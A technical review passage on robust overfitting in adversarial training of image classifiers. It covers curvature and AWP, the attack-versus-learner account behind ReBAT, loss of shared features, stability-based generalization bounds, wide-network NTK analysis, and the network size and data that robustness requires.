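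That contrast may only reflect how closely each network fits its training data. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This curvature is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. A normally trained network can become that confident on nearly all its training images, so its curvature would fall close to zero even if flatness did not improve accuracy on new images.

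AWP, which trains at weights shifted to raise the loss, kept both curvature and gradient noise from growing much. The 20th-largest eigenvalue stayed roughly constant, but the robust training loss remained high. Xu and Zhang suggest that AWP suppresses some curvature the network needs to learn robust features, and propose penalizing only selected directions. They used a weight shift of 1%, the upper end of the range in which Wu and colleagues saw gains, so a smaller shift might have restricted learning less. The claim that AWP penalizes too much would be better supported if a selective version improved both training and test robustness.

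### Is the learner too strong for the attack?

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between the attack and the learner (the algorithm that updates the weights). At a high learning rate, the two are balanced. The attack adds patterns that the network associates with another class, and the learner can fit only some of the resulting images. Cutting the learning rate lets the learner make finer adjustments, so it starts to memorize the others.

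Suppose the attack adds dog-like patterns to a training picture of a cat, and the network learns to call the result a cat. The network now partly associates those patterns with cats. An attacker can then push the prediction for a test picture of a dog towards "cat" by strengthening patterns that already belong to dogs, which is easier than introducing the features of a different animal.

To check for memorization, Wang and colleagues saved perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a learning rate cut, the network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly at epoch 150 or later, whereas with a cut it classified most of them correctly. This result is consistent with memorization, but a network that had learned its training images better for any reason would also do well on this test.

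The pattern of mistakes is a more specific test. If the network often mistook attacked cats for dogs in training before the learning rate cut, it should more often mistake attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the cut and was almost absent without one. Similarity between classes could explain some of the correlation, since cats and dogs are easy to confuse in both directions. Comparing the growth in dog-to-cat errors with the growth in cat-to-dog errors would help rule that out.

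If imbalance is the cause, a stronger attack should restore the balance. After the learning rate cut, Wang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255, 12/255 or 16/255 and kept the test budget at 8/255. The stronger attacks reduced the decline, although 16/255 also lowered robustness. They also tried halving the learning rate instead of dividing it by ten, and the robustness of a running average of the weights then peaked higher and declined only slightly.

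The full method, ReBAT, combines a smaller cut in the learning rate with a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to those of its averaged copy. ReBAT++ adds the stronger attack. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the best checkpoint chosen by 20-step PGD on validation images.

| Training method | ResNet-18, AutoAttack, best → final (%) | ResNet-18, clean, best → final (%) | Wide ResNet 34-10, AutoAttack, best → final (%) |
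|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51 → 42.31 | 81.61 → 84.67 | 51.94 → 45.87 |
| AWP | 50.09 → 49.85 | 81.11 → 80.62 | 53.32 → 53.38 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 → 51.22 | 81.86 → 81.91 | 54.78 → 54.80 |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49 → 51.39 | 78.71 → 78.85 | 54.80 → 54.91 |

ReBAT removes the decline and beats AWP by more than a point. ReBAT++ adds little under AutoAttack and lowers clean accuracy by about three points. These results are weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments that change one thing at a time, because averaged weights and softer targets could help even if there were no imbalance between attack and learner.

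### The loss of shared features

Wei and colleagues attribute the damage to features that the network stops using. Their measure, introduced earlier, starts from the last layer, where each class score is a sum of contributions from individual features. They average these contributions over the attacked test images of each class, compare every pair of classes by cosine similarity, and add up the positive values. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the drop from 25.6 to 9.0 after the peak means that average similarity fell from about 0.28 to 0.10.

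Late in training, one-hot labels push the network to drop features that classes share. Suppose an image of a car has a score of 4 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for each of the eight other classes. The network gives car a probability of 78%, and truck gets about half of the remainder. If shared features such as wheels add 4 to both scores, the probability of car rises to 88%, but truck now gets nearly all of the remainder. More evidence of wheels can't reduce the loss much further, so training shifts weight to features that only cars have. Wheels would still have helped the network tell the car from a frog when the image is attacked.

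On this account, the decline begins when the training loss gets low enough, and the learning rate matters only because cutting it makes the loss fall quickly. Distillation provides some support. Its softened labels let the truck class keep part of the probability, and Wei and colleagues found that with distillation, shared-feature use did not differ much between the best and final checkpoints. They also examined images that only the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack. For one car, the best checkpoint relied on the whole vehicle and the final one on the roof. These selected examples illustrate the idea but don't show how common the change is.

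### The wrong attack objective

Another possible cause is the loss that the attack maximizes. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that raising the cross-entropy loss is a poor substitute for causing mistakes. With three classes, an attack that leaves the correct class at 34% and the others at 33% each gives a loss of 1.08 but no error. Probabilities of 45% for the correct class and 50% for a wrong one give a loss of only 0.80, yet the network is wrong. Their method, BETA (best targeted attack), tries each wrong class in turn and maximizes its lead over the correct one. They report no robust overfitting when training with BETA. However, the mismatch between loss and errors exists from the first epoch, so it can't by itself explain why the decline begins only when the learning rate drops.

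### Which predictions separate these accounts?

Large perturbation budgets help distinguish the curvature explanation from the one based on the balance between attack and learner. Wang and colleagues found that the decline grew with the training budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank. They expected this because a very strong attack can still match the learner after the learning rate is cut. The smaller drops that Wei and colleagues measured above 8/255 fit this pattern. Xu and Zhang found that curvature kept rising up to 12/255, the largest budget they tried. If it continued to rise at 16/255 and 20/255 while the decline shrank, curvature alone could not determine the size of the decline.

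Training loss and learning rate usually change together, but an experiment could separate them. A network trained on fewer images, with normal weight decay and a constant learning rate of 0.1, might reach the low robust training loss that other networks reach only after the learning rate is cut. The shared-feature account predicts a decline in that network, while the curvature account predicts little or no decline because the stability cap would keep the network's curvature below 38.

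Weight averaging tests the part of the curvature account that concerns jitter. It removes much of the jitter without lowering the learning rate, so it should provide the early benefit of a cut while the cap on curvature stays low. Wang and colleagues got roughly this result when they halved the learning rate. Rice and colleagues had found that, without averaging, a cut to 0.05 gave a peak 2.6 points below the usual cut to 0.01, but with averaged weights the smaller cut gave the higher peak.

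The two accounts based on features may describe the same change. Memorizing dog-like patterns as signs of a cat could be one way a network loses the features that cats and dogs share. Measuring shared-feature use and the reversed mistakes in the same run, at each update after the learning rate cut, would show whether they change together or one changes first.

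## Does theory predict that longer adversarial training generalizes worse?

Theory is consistent with longer adversarial training generalizing worse, but does not prove that it must in the networks used on CIFAR-10. Most results are upper bounds on the gap between training and test loss. These bounds grow with the number of training steps, and some of that growth remains no matter how large the training set is. One analysis gives a definite prediction for the outcome of long training, but only for extremely wide networks.

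### How a single training example can limit the gap

Uniform stability measures how much a trained model depends on any one training example. Suppose a researcher trains a model on a dataset S, replaces one example to get S′, and trains again. The training algorithm A is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair and every example z,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S),z)-h(A(S'),z)\big]\le s$$

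Here h is the adversarial loss, and the average is over the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples.

A stable algorithm cannot have a large generalization gap. Let zᵢ be the i-th of n training examples and zᵢ′ a new example from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the dataset with zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ. Because the two examples are interchangeable, the first model's average loss on zᵢ′ equals the second model's average loss on zᵢ. Both are losses on unseen examples, so the expected gap between test and training loss is

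$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)-h(A(S),z_i)\big]\le s$$

Each term compares two models on the same example, one trained without it and one trained with it.

Hardt, Recht and Singer used this idea in 2016 to explain why ordinary training generalizes well. In their simplest case, the loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys, and smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Two runs train on S and S′ with the examples in the same order. On most steps both runs use the same example, and with a small enough learning rate η, such a step cannot increase the distance between their weights. The distance can grow only when the replaced example comes up, about once in n steps, and then by at most 2ηG, where G is the largest possible size of the gradient. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2GηT/n. This limits the gap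 in loss to 2G²ηT/n, which halves if the training set doubles in size.

### Why the gradient jumps under attack

The adversarial loss is not smooth, because a small change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation. For a model with one weight θ and a loss of θ(x + δ), the worst perturbation is ε when θ is positive and −ε when θ is negative, so the adversarial loss is θx + ε|θ|. Its gradient is x + ε for positive θ and x − ε for negative θ. With ε = 0.03, moving θ from −0.0001 to 0.0001 changes the gradient by 0.06.

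Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, describe such a loss as approximately smooth. For any two sets of weights,

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1,z)-\nabla h(\theta_2,z)\|\le \beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2K\varepsilon$$

The constant β limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights change with the perturbation held fixed, and K limits how fast it changes as the image changes. The term 2Kε arises because the worst perturbations for the two sets of weights can lie on opposite sides of the original image, up to 2ε apart. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used the same inequality to explain why PGD training fails to memorize random labels.

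Because of the jump, the two runs' weights can move apart by up to 2Kεη even on a step where both use the same example. This can happen on almost every step, however many examples there are.

### The bound and its two parts

For convex losses and a constant learning rate, Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected gap in adversarial loss is at most

$$\underbrace{2GK\varepsilon\,\eta T}_{\text{budget term}}+\underbrace{\frac{2G^2\eta T}{n}}_{\text{data term}}$$

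Both terms grow with training, but only the data term shrinks as the training set gets larger. When the perturbation budget is zero, the budget term vanishes and the bound is the same as for ordinary training.

Stopping early helps because the bound on the gap rises while the training loss falls. Xiao and colleagues account for both by adding a bound on how far the training loss is from its minimum, D²/(ηT) + G²η, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The table shows an example with G = K = D = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 8/255 and 50,000 training examples. These constants are illustrative and do not come from a real network.

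| Training steps | Budget term | Data term | Remaining training error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.00004 | 1.010 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 0.251 | 0.00016 | 0.260 | 0.51 |
| 1,600 | 1.004 | 0.00064 | 0.073 | 1.08 |
| 16,000 | 10.039 | 0.00640 | 0.016 | 10.06 |

The total is lowest after about 400 steps. Without the budget term, it would keep falling until about 15,800 steps, when it would reach 0.02. The budget term is about 1,600 times the data term throughout, so collecting more data would barely change the total.

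Averaging all the weights from training halves both terms of the gap bound, because the earlier weights have had less time to separate. But the averaged model's bound still grows in proportion to T, so this result alone would not explain a run with no decline in robust accuracy.

If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, each step also pulls the two runs together, so the budget term levels off instead of growing.

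For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, each step can also multiply the existing distance by 1 + ηβ, so the bound would grow exponentially at a constant learning rate. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the learning rate is at most a constant divided by the step number t. Their bound again has a part that grows with T and does not shrink with n. But over the standard CIFAR-10 run, this limit on the learning rate would fall by a factor of 78,000, whereas the actual schedule cuts the rate by a factor of 100.

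### Does the bound match the measured curves?

An upper bound on error can grow while the error itself stays the same. To explain robust overfitting, a growing bound would at least have to track changes in measured robustness.

Xiao and colleagues compared the shape of their bound with training curves but did not calculate its value. They trained pre-activation ResNet-18 networks with PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets, which is consistent with the bound's budget term. They judged the fall to be nearly proportional to T at small budgets and closer to √T at large ones.

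They connect the √T shape to a lower bound, but that bound is on the distance between the two runs' final weights, not on test loss. For an artificial loss, the weights end at least on the order of Kεη√T apart, however large the dataset, because one run stays still while the other keeps moving in new directions at right angles to one another. So for some approximately smooth losses, more data cannot keep the weights close together. This does not imply that a real network's test loss must rise, since two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

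The learning rate is a bigger problem for this explanation. Both terms are proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and in the standard CIFAR-10 schedule, about 95% of that sum comes before the first cut. The bound therefore grows quickly while robust test accuracy is still improving and hardly grows during the decline. Most of the 41-point robust generalization gap in Wu, Xia and Wang's ResNet-18 run appeared after that cut.

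The bound also fits poorly with results at constant learning rates. After the same number of steps, it is ten times larger at a rate of 0.1 than at 0.01. Yet robust accuracy declined in these runs at 0.01, while it held steady to the end in the control run by Wang, Li and colleagues, which never cut the rate. The bound doesn't fit results at large perturbation budgets well either, because its budget term keeps growing with ε while the measured decline shrinks at the largest budgets.

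The values are also too large to be informative. With G = K = 1, the standard 200-epoch schedule gives a budget term of about 260, while the robust test loss of an overfitted network is about 4. None of this contradicts the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on the gap, but the theorem does not explain the timing of robust overfitting.

### Earlier and later stability bounds

In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng treated the adversarial loss as a general non-smooth function. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, give their bound for convex losses, up to constant factors, as

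$$G^2\eta\sqrt{T}+\frac{G^2\eta T}{n}$$

The first term does not depend on the perturbation budget, so it stays the same even when the budget is zero and training is no longer adversarial. This is a serious weakness because ordinary training rarely overfits in this way. The 2022 bound corrects it, but it grows with T instead of √T. With the constants in the table, and ignoring constant factors, the older bound becomes smaller after about 250 steps, which is less than one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Both bounds hold, so the older one is more informative for long runs, though the newer one still better describes the effect of the budget.

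Also in 2021, Farnia and Ozdaglar obtained a bound with only a data term by assuming that the attacker's problem is strongly concave. The worst perturbation is then unique and shifts gradually as the weights change, so the gradient does not jump. Attacks on deep networks do not satisfy this assumption.

Uniform stability is measured on the worst possible datasets. Wang, Liu and Gao instead use on-average stability, which averages over datasets drawn from the actual distribution. Their bound for the convex case depends on how much gradients vary between examples and how far the initial model's robust loss is from the best achievable. But these quantities affect only the terms divided by n, and the budget term stays the same.

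Most of their results also cover only one pass through the training data, whereas robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 usually begins after about 100 passes. They do prove a bound for several passes, but it includes the trained model's robust test loss. A rise in that loss would also raise the bound, which makes it hard to use as a prediction.

Wang, Liu and Gao compared their theory with experiments on ResNet-18. The robust generalization gap was already large at a budget of 2/255 and, as expected, grew as the budget increased to 8/255. They also changed the data distribution by adding small perturbations, designed to make adversarial training less effective, to both the training and test images. On CIFAR-100, stronger versions of one such attack narrowed the gap between training and test robustness on the altered data. A bound that depends on the data distribution can reflect this change, but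 the uniform-stability bounds stay the same.

Xu and Zhang describe a group of theoretical results whose bounds are often loose and mostly depend on assumptions that differ from practice. They include in this group the stability analyses by Xing, Song and Cheng, by Xiao and colleagues, and by Tian and Mao (2025). In their own PAC-Bayes account, Xu and Zhang follow learning rate, curvature and gradient noise over time. Bounds on the model size or number of examples that robust learning requires do not depend on training length.

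### An algorithm designed to remove the budget term

If gradient jumps cause robust overfitting, an algorithm that smooths them out should prevent it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, propose one based on the Moreau envelope, a standard way of smoothing a function that has sharp corners. It keeps a second set of weights, u, and solves

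$$\min_{u}\;\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(\theta,z_i)+\frac{p}{2}\,\|\theta-u\|^2$$

The penalty pulls θ towards u with strength p. It does not change the best solution, because it is zero when the two sets of weights are equal. In practice, θ trains for an epoch, after which u moves part of the way towards it:

$$u\leftarrow\frac{t-1}{t}\,u+\frac{1}{t}\,\theta$$

After t epochs, u is simply the average of the weights at the end of each epoch, and it serves as the final model.

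In the convex case, replacing one training example moves the exact solution for θ by at most 2G/(pn), a bound with no budget term. The function minimized over u is also smooth. In the one-weight example with ε = 0.03 and p = 1, its gradient changes gradually over an interval 0.06 wide instead of jumping at one point.

The proof extends to weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding a large enough quadratic term. If the clean loss is smooth, the adversarial loss is weakly convex. The resulting bound shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but grows with the number of training steps T, at a slower than linear rate. On a dataset of fixed size such as CIFAR-10, the theory therefore still allows generalization to worsen as training continues.

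The guarantee also requires a very accurate solution for θ before each update of u. Xiao and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of n² steps in the convex case, or about 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, compared with a few hundred steps in an actual epoch.

Xiao and colleagues compared the algorithms on a toy problem that matches the theory. They estimated the centre of a 10-dimensional normal distribution using a loss with sharp corners and between 10 and 100,000 samples. As the number of samples grew, the generalization gap quickly approached zero with the new method, but it did not approach zero with stochastic gradient descent.

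The new method also removed the visible decline in robust test accuracy in 200-epoch PGD training runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at 8/255. The table gives its AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet 28-10. The paper does not state which checkpoint it evaluated, so these results show the gain in robustness but not how much of the decline the method prevented.

| Training loss | Extra unlabelled images | Usual algorithm (%) | Moreau-envelope method (%) | Gain (points) |
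|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | No | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| PGD | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

For each training loss, the gain is about the same with and without extra images. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for their theory, which adds the budget and data terms together. But two remedies that work in unrelated ways could also have additive effects. The theory does not explain why the gain is about four times as large with TRADES as with PGD training.

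Further tests suggest that weight averaging provides most of the benefit. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, setting p to zero, which leaves plain weight averaging, gave a robust accuracy of 63.17%. Values of p from 0.00001 to 100,000 gave between 62.40% and 63.86%, with no clear trend. By contrast, making u simply copy the latest θ lowered robust accuracy to 56.86%. (The attack behind these figures is not stated.)

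Training should have diverged at p = 100,000. The penalty adds p to the curvature in every direction, and gradient descent with the usual momentum is stable only up to a curvature of 3,800, even at a learning rate of 0.001. The penalty may therefore not have acted as described. Either way, these experiments are better evidence for weight averaging than for the stability theory, which gives no such guarantee for plain averaging.

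### What happens in very wide networks?

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, study how the network changes during training instead of bounding the generalization gap. They use the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks. Each weight in such a network barely has to change during training, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights, which makes the network's behaviour much easier to calculate. Fu and Wang prove that this approximation also works for adversarial training, and for squared loss they derive an explicit formula for how the linearized network changes over time.

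According to their formula, a very wide network trained adversarially for long enough becomes the network that ordinary training would have produced, so it loses the robustness it had gained. This is a much stronger claim than a growing upper bound because it predicts the end point of training.

Fu and Wang also turned the theory into Adv-NTK, a method for training infinitely wide networks. On real datasets, networks trained this way were about as robust as ordinary finite-width networks. This supports using the linear approximation, but it is only indirect evidence that finite-width networks lose robustness in the way the theory predicts.

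The networks in most robust overfitting experiments remain far from the predicted end point. Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet still had 48.6% robust accuracy after 200 epochs, whereas ordinary training leaves a network with almost none. Its clean accuracy rose, as the theory suggests, but only by half a point. Doubling its width made the drop in robust accuracy slightly smaller. In Chengyu Dong and colleagues' longest runs, robust accuracy eventually began to rise again. Those experiments used cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and their networks may be too narrow for the approximation to hold. A closer test would train increasingly wide networks with squared loss and check whether their predictions on test images approach those of normally trained networks.

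## Is a robust classifier too complex to learn from the data available?

Robust classification can require a far larger network and more training data than ordinary classification, at least on some artificial data. This may help explain why networks can resist attacks on nearly all their training images but only about half of their test images. These requirements cannot explain why robust test accuracy falls after its peak, because the network and the training set stay the same size throughout a run.

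A network can misclassify new images under attack for several reasons. It may be too small to represent a robust classifier. The training data may not be enough to distinguish a robust classifier from others that fit the data equally well. Or the network and data may both be sufficient, but training produces a different classifier.

### How large must a robust network be?

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size sufficient to resist attacks on a fixed training set with the size needed to resist them on new inputs. It assumes that inputs from its two classes are at least a distance s apart, so a robust classifier exists for any attack budget below s/2.

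About Nd weights are enough to classify N training examples with d values each correctly under attack, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires a perturbation budget below s/4. Some training sets need at least on the order of √(Nd) weights. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million and √(Nd) is about 12,000. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, which is between these two figures, so it is unsurprising that it can fit most of its perturbed training images.

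New inputs are much harder. For some data, robust error stays above a fixed level unless the number of weights is at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{(d-1)/6}$$

With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values per image and a separation of 0.212, this is about 10³⁴⁵.

The proof places data points on a grid with a spacing of about s in every direction except the last. The last coordinate is slightly above 0.5 for one class and slightly below it for the other, so a single threshold classifies every clean point. But an attacker can move the last coordinate of any point to exactly 0.5, so a robust classifier has to store the class of each grid position. With s = 0.2 and ten coordinates, there are 5⁹ positions, or nearly two million, and their classes need not follow any pattern. A small network can produce only a limited number of labelings, so for some arrangement of the classes it misclassifies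 a fixed share of the positions.

Photographs are not labeled this arbitrarily, so 10³⁴⁵ is not an estimate for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also consider data on a k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional input space, citing work that compressed MNIST images from 784 values to about 10. For such data, the sufficient network size grows exponentially with k instead of d, up to a logarithmic factor. But this result covers only attacks that keep the image on the surface, and PGD can move it off. The matching lower bound is on the order of (s√(d/k))^(−k/2). At CIFAR-10's dimension and separation, it exceeds a single weight only if k is above about 138, so it is uninformative for smaller k.

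Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are poor. Limited expressive power might explain why robust test accuracy peaks so low, but not why it then declines. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 53.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a network of that size can represent a classifier about ten points more robust than the one that full training produces.

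### Size and smoothness

The law of robustness relates a network's size to its smoothness. A function is smooth in this sense if it has a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a broad class of data, fitting noisy labels on N training examples of dimension d with a smooth function takes at least on the order of Nd weights, about d times as many as fitting them without requiring smoothness.

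More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected this smoothness to the gap between robust test loss and robust training loss. They use squared loss and labels with noise variance v. No model can have an average test loss below v, because the noise is unpredictable. If the clean training loss is R, an attack of size ε can raise it to at most (√R + Lε)². The gap is therefore at least

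$$v-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

For a model that fits its training labels exactly, with v = 0.1, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09. Without an attack, the same formula gives 0.10, so it describes ordinary overfitting to noise rather than a difficulty specific to robustness. The formula also gives no positive bound when labels are noiseless, but Donhauser and colleagues still found robust overfitting in that case.

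### A cheaper solution

Memorizing the training set takes far fewer weights than robustness can require. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, used this to explain how a network can have high clean accuracy, resist attacks on its training images and still fail under attack on new ones. They start with an ordinary, non-robust classifier g and change its answers only near the training examples:

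$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon \text{ for some training example } i\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This classifier withstands every attack on the training set. On new images it behaves almost exactly like g, so it is accurate on clean inputs but vulnerable to attack. It needs only about Nd more weights than g, whereas a classifier that is also robust on new images can need exponentially many.

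Real adversarially trained networks keep most of their robust test accuracy even after a full training run, whereas the constructed classifier f would have almost none. Much of what real networks learn therefore carries over to new images.

Li and Li also tested how network size affects robust fitting. On MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, at several sizes with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The three smallest versions predicted the same digit for every image, giving a robust training accuracy of 11.7%, although standard training produced accurate classifiers at those sizes. Larger versions exceeded 99%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, widening a 34-layer Wide ResNet from a factor of 1 to 10 raised robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%. The robust generalization gap stayed large at first, then gradually narrowed as the networks grew. Robust fitting takes more capacity than clean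 fitting, but these experiments cannot show whether robustness on new images requires exponential size.

### How training can end in memorization

Training may not find a simple robust classifier even when one exists. To study this, Li and Li analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial inputs in which one patch is signal and the rest are noise, similar to those in the transformer study by Zhang and colleagues. The signal is a fixed direction multiplied by α for one class and −α for the other. The training attack can change only the signal, and its budget is nearly α, so it can remove almost all of the signal. The loss combines clean and attacked examples.

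Training then proceeds in three steps:

1. The network learns the signal, mostly from the clean examples, until it classifies them well.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops, because the attacked examples contain so little of it.
3. The network memorizes the noise patches, which identify individual training examples, until it classifies those examples correctly under attack.

As the patches get larger, clean test error and robust training error approach zero, while robust test error approaches at least 50%. As in a real training run, the network learns useful features first and memorizes later. But Li and Li prove only how training ends, not that robust test accuracy was higher before the third step. The attack removes nearly all the signal, so the network may have had little robustness to lose.

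The simulation used 20 training examples, on which the network reached 100% robust accuracy. On test data, its clean accuracy was 98.5% and its robust accuracy was 17.5%. The robust test accuracy is hard to interpret because the signal strength and the attack budget were both 10. An attack of that size can erase the signal and make the two classes identical, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy. Repeating the simulation with a budget of 5 and measuring robust test accuracy throughout training would show whether it can peak and then decline in this model.

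### How many examples does robustness take?

Even a large enough network needs data from which it can learn the right classifier. The network size and the amount of data required are related. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* that for some distributions, the number of training examples needed to generalize exceeds the size of a network that can represent the data.

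*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) isolates the role of data with a simple example. The points in one class are normally distributed around θ, and those in the other around −θ. A linear classifier can estimate θ by reversing the sign of every example from the second class and then averaging all the examples. It uses this estimate as its weights, multiplying each input coordinate by its weight and adding the results. The sign of the sum gives the predicted class.

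Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every entry of θ is 1, and the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 5. The table shows approximate results for an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.25. Scores are for examples of the first class.

| Training examples | Average score | Standard deviation of score | Reduction under attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,170 | Over 99.9 | About 50 |
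| 10 | 10,000 | 940 | 3,770 | Over 99.9 | Over 99.9 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 500 | 2,500 | Over 99.9 | Over 99.9 |

With one training example, the estimated weights are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels out in the score of a clean input, but an attacker can choose the direction of each change to the input so that it lowers the correct class's score. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough to make the classifier robust.

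Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example can be enough for a clean error below 1%, but that an equally low robust error requires on the order of ε²√d examples, where ε is the perturbation budget and d is the input dimension. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, however large its network. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) shorten this requirement to √d, which treats the budget as fixed and omits the logarithm. At a fixed budget, multiplying the input dimension by 100 multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly 10. At very small budgets, one example is still enough for a low robust error.

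The type of data also matters. In a second model, each feature of an example is 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern only slightly more often than chance. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each feature to 1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is then enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Adding a rounding step to their networks greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness.

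Their results on photographs are less conclusive. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving at a smaller training set than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet had clean accuracy of about 87%. It fitted its perturbed training images almost perfectly but had only 47% robust test accuracy. A shortage of data could explain that gap, but so could most of the other proposed causes of robust overfitting. Experiments that add training images, covered in a later section, test the effect of data more directly.

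### When adversarial training backfires

With very little data, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than standard training would. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) found this for attacks that hide the object, for instance by covering part of it or blurring it.

The proof covers linear classifiers on noiseless data. Each example's first input is r/2 or −r/2, depending on its class, and its other inputs are random noise. The attack can change only the first input, by at most ε. When there are fewer training examples than inputs, training can fit every example and converges to the classifier with the widest margin. That classifier weights the first input in proportion to r/2 − ε, the signal left after the training attack.

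With r = 12 and a training budget of 4.5, for example, the remaining signal falls from 6 to 1.5, so the classifier gives the signal only a quarter as much weight relative to the noise. With 1,000 inputs, 50 training examples, a noise standard deviation of 1 and the same attack at test time, robust accuracy would be about 98% after standard training and 70% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier is less sensitive to changes in the signal, but it makes so many more mistakes on clean examples that its robust accuracy is lower.

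The same pattern appeared with real images. Clarysse and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds under attacks that brightened or darkened the bird. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy when there were fewer than about 200 training images and raised it when there were more. They also trained a ResNet-18 on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 2 by 2 black squares. Adversarial training again hurt until there were enough training images.

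This differs from robust overfitting because the comparison is between two training methods instead of two checkpoints, and the harm persisted with early stopping. The mechanism still resembles Li and Li's, because in both models the training attack hides the signal, so the classifier relies more on noise that happens to match the training labels.

### Overfitted networks that stay robust

Other results show that close fitting need not ruin robustness. Shi and colleagues avoid Li and colleagues' exponential size by assuming that class probabilities change smoothly between inputs. Let α be the number of times the probability function can be differentiated, with bounded derivatives, and let ζ be the smallest difference between any input's class probability and 50%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with about

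$$\zeta^{-d/\alpha}+N$$

weights can fit all N perturbed training examples and still be robust on new ones. With CIFAR-10's dimension and ζ = 0.1, the first term is 10³⁰⁷² for α = 1 but only 1,000 for α = 1,024. The escape from exponential size therefore depends on extreme smoothness, which nobody has shown for photographs.

In their networks, a wrong training label causes errors only near its training example. It affects clean inputs within a distance ε of the example, and inputs within 2ε when there is an attacker, who can move them towards the example. The excess robust error is at most on the order of N(4ε)^d, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is below 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰. The bound is this small because it assumes that inputs are spread fairly evenly through the space. Real images occupy only a small part of the space, so the constant omitted here could be enormous.

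The proof also requires a perturbation budget below one-sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs. At a budget of 8/255, every pair of images must be more than 0.188 apart. CIFAR-10 images from different classes would meet this condition, but near-duplicates within a class would not. Shi and colleagues also conclude that some robust generalization gap is inevitable, but their lower bound is proportional to the error of the best possible classifier, so it is zero when labels are certain.

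Shi and colleagues prove only that such networks exist, but Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent finds one in a simplified model of a transformer. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits its training data almost perfectly but still does well on new data. Earlier studies had proved that this happens in adversarially trained linear classifiers and two-layer networks.

The main condition for transformers is that N × SNR² must be large enough, where N is the number of training examples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Halving the SNR therefore requires four times as many examples. At moderate perturbation budgets, where the attention mechanism stops learning, the number of examples required also grows in inverse proportion to the target training loss, so a target of 0.01 could require on the order of a hundred times as many.

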